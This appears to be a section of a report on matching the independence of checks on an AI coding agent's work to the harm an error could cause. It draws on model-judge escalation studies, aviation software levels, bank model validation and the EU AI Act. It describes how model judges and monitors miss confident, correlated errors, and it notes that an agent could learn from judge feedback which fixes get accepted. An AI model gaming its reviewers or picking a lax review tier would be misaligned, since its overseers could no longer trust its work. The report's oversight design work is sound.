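In a test on chatbot conversations, the target was 85% agreement with people. Three models used in sequence met it in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while deciding 63% of the comparisons. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, supplied fewer than a fifth of the verdicts in the sequence. When it had to decide every comparison, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. People also disagreed with each other more on the comparisons that the models left undecided, so one person's answer may not settle them.

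The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample comes from the same source as the work the judge will see. It still held in a test where the sample and the new work came from different chatbots. The work would change more if an agent learned from the judge's comments which fixes get accepted.

The shop should also set its limit on the share of wrong fixes that the judge accepts, rather than on how often the judge agrees with engineers. In the worked example, a judge that confidently accepted every fix that passed the tests would agree with accurate engineers 97.5% of the time. It would satisfy a 95% agreement guarantee without catching any errors.

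### Confident errors never reach the next judge

Escalation fails when the cheap judge is confident but wrong. Suppose it reviews 40 wrong fixes, 20 with slips and 20 that misread "retry". It is unsure about 15 of the slips and 2 of the misreadings, so it escalates those to an engineer, and it confidently accepts the other 23 fixes. Even a perfect engineer can catch only the 17 that were escalated.

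A stronger model might not have caught those 23 either, because models tend to share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident verdicts of Jev, a decision model, which are the ones an escalation system would keep. On the seven datasets with graded scales, chat models repeated 81% to 93% of Jev's errors among these verdicts, compared with an expected 34% to 64%.

They then simulated escalation from Jev to a chat model. On seven of nine datasets, escalation matched the best chat model at less than half the cost. But with thresholds chosen on separate data, it was less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, escalation to the cheaper chat models never gained more than 2.7 points. Escalation of this kind saves money on judging but does little to reduce errors.

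To help find confident errors, the shop could send every change to payment identifiers to an engineer, whatever the judge's confidence, and have engineers examine a random sample of the other accepted fixes. A 10% sample would contain two or three of the 23 errors on average, which could reveal the misreading but would not stop the remaining errors.

### Software levels in aviation

Aviation has long matched the independence of its checks to the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for software in commercial aircraft, has five levels. A safety assessment assigns the level from the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* gives the number of objectives at each level:

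| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: possible deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: possible serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: reduced safety margins, discomfort | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly reduced margins or more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

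Rapita Systems, which sells aviation testing tools, gives slightly higher counts of objectives that require independence (33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D). By either count, that number rises much faster than the total number of objectives. By Ansys' figures, moving from level C to level A adds only 9 objectives, but six times as many require independence.

Independence here means that someone other than the author verifies the item. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, which summarises the official guidance, explains that this keeps one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. A suitable tool can replace the second person. The verifier can also work for the same company and manager as the author, which is less separation than IEEE 1012 describes.

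Whoever wrote the code is not allowed to write the tests for low-level requirements but may write those for high-level ones, on the reasoning that people develop high-level requirements together. That reasoning is less reassuring for agent loops, because an agent interprets "retry" without discussing it with colleagues. The meaning of "retry" is a high-level question, so the shop would do better to apply independence to the high-level tests first.

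### Model validation in banking

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and regulators expect them to check those models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties the rigour of validation to a model's materiality, which depends on how much of the business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A bank may only need to keep a record of an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it more material.

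The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. The last condition is easy to overlook in an agent loop. It is not met if the proposer can dismiss the reviewer's objections and nobody else can settle the dispute.

Banks should also assess the combined risk of all their models, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. For the shop, this would mean checking whether the agent, the tests and the grader all take their definition of "retry" from the same document.

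The guidance is not binding, and the Federal Reserve expects it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on both types of AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank can apply the guidance's principles to its coding agents, but the guidance does not specify which checks to use.

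### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in deciding access to essential services. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The article also mentions automation bias. The shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

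Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches a passer-by to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

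None of these obligations applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

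A second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 30% of false matches and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both see the same high confidence score, both will miss almost 20%. The rule requires the two people to verify matches separately, but not to use different evidence.

The shop can apply the same reasoning to a second engineer. In the worked example, adding one would be worth the $40 cost if L were above about $12,700, assuming the two engineers' misses were unrelated. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, L would have to be above about $25,400.

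### From actions to evaluators

Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an opinion piece by an engineer who helps companies modernise old software, recommends writing down what each check costs, who performs it and what it proves. Its checks for generated code range from compiling the program to a shadow run, in which the new version processes a copy of live traffic and a program compares the results with the old version's. It also recommends asking an expert to confirm or correct each business rule in a 2,500-word document, rather than asking whether the document looks right. Checking each rule takes about the same time and produces a usable result.

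The table below assigns evaluators according to the harm an error could do. The assignments are a judgement based on the costs and miss rates in this report's examples and studies, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Action | If an error gets through | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Run a command in a sandbox | The agent loses some time | Sandbox limits and automatic checks |
| Edit a help page | Readers see a mistake until someone corrects it | Format check, plus a model grader with the source material |
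| Change an isolated feature that the shop can switch off | Some customers have trouble for a few hours | Tests, hidden tests and a model grader, with random human audits |
| Change code that many other parts use | Later work builds on the mistake | The same checks, plus an engineer's approval of the plan |
| Change how the server identifies payments | Customers may pay twice for weeks | Tests with the real app, a shadow run, and an engineer's approval of the plan and release |
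| Issue refunds | Money leaves the shop and may be hard to recover | A limit enforced by a program, a trial run, and a person who approves the listed payments |
| Permanently delete customer records | Nobody can restore them | Blocked by default; a verified backup and two people's separate approval for exceptions |

For the most critical requirements, Sion and April would allow a formal proof to replace tests where the code is suitable.

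### The case against fixed tiers

A table like this is easy to follow and audit, and nobody has to estimate a loss for every change. But the type of action is only a rough guide to the risk, because a $5 refund and a batch of 212 refunds fall in the same row. The Federal Reserve similarly notes that the same model may pose different risks at two banks.

Small actions can also add up. If refunds under $50 need no approval, an agent that repeats a mistake a thousand times can lose up to $50,000 before anyone has to approve a refund. The shop therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each refund.

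Assigning a tier is a judgement that can be wrong. For example, moving the payment identifiers into session storage looked like routine tuning but brought back the double charges. If the proposer chooses the tier, the misunderstanding that caused the error may also lead it to choose too low a tier. A program can instead set a minimum tier based on the files and data a change touches, and an evaluator can raise the tier but not lower it.

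Tiers also go out of date. If a new model cuts the agent's error rate from 5% to 1% and the miss rates stay the same, the engineer's threshold rises from about $3,800 to about $19,000, and many reviews then cost more than they save. But a new model can also change the miss rates, so the shop should measure them again before it drops a review.

Sion and April propose revising the checks after release too, by turning each incident that contradicts an assumption into a new requirement or an open question. For example, if a customer pays twice after logging in again, the shop would add that case to its tests and assign all changes to session storage to the payments tier.
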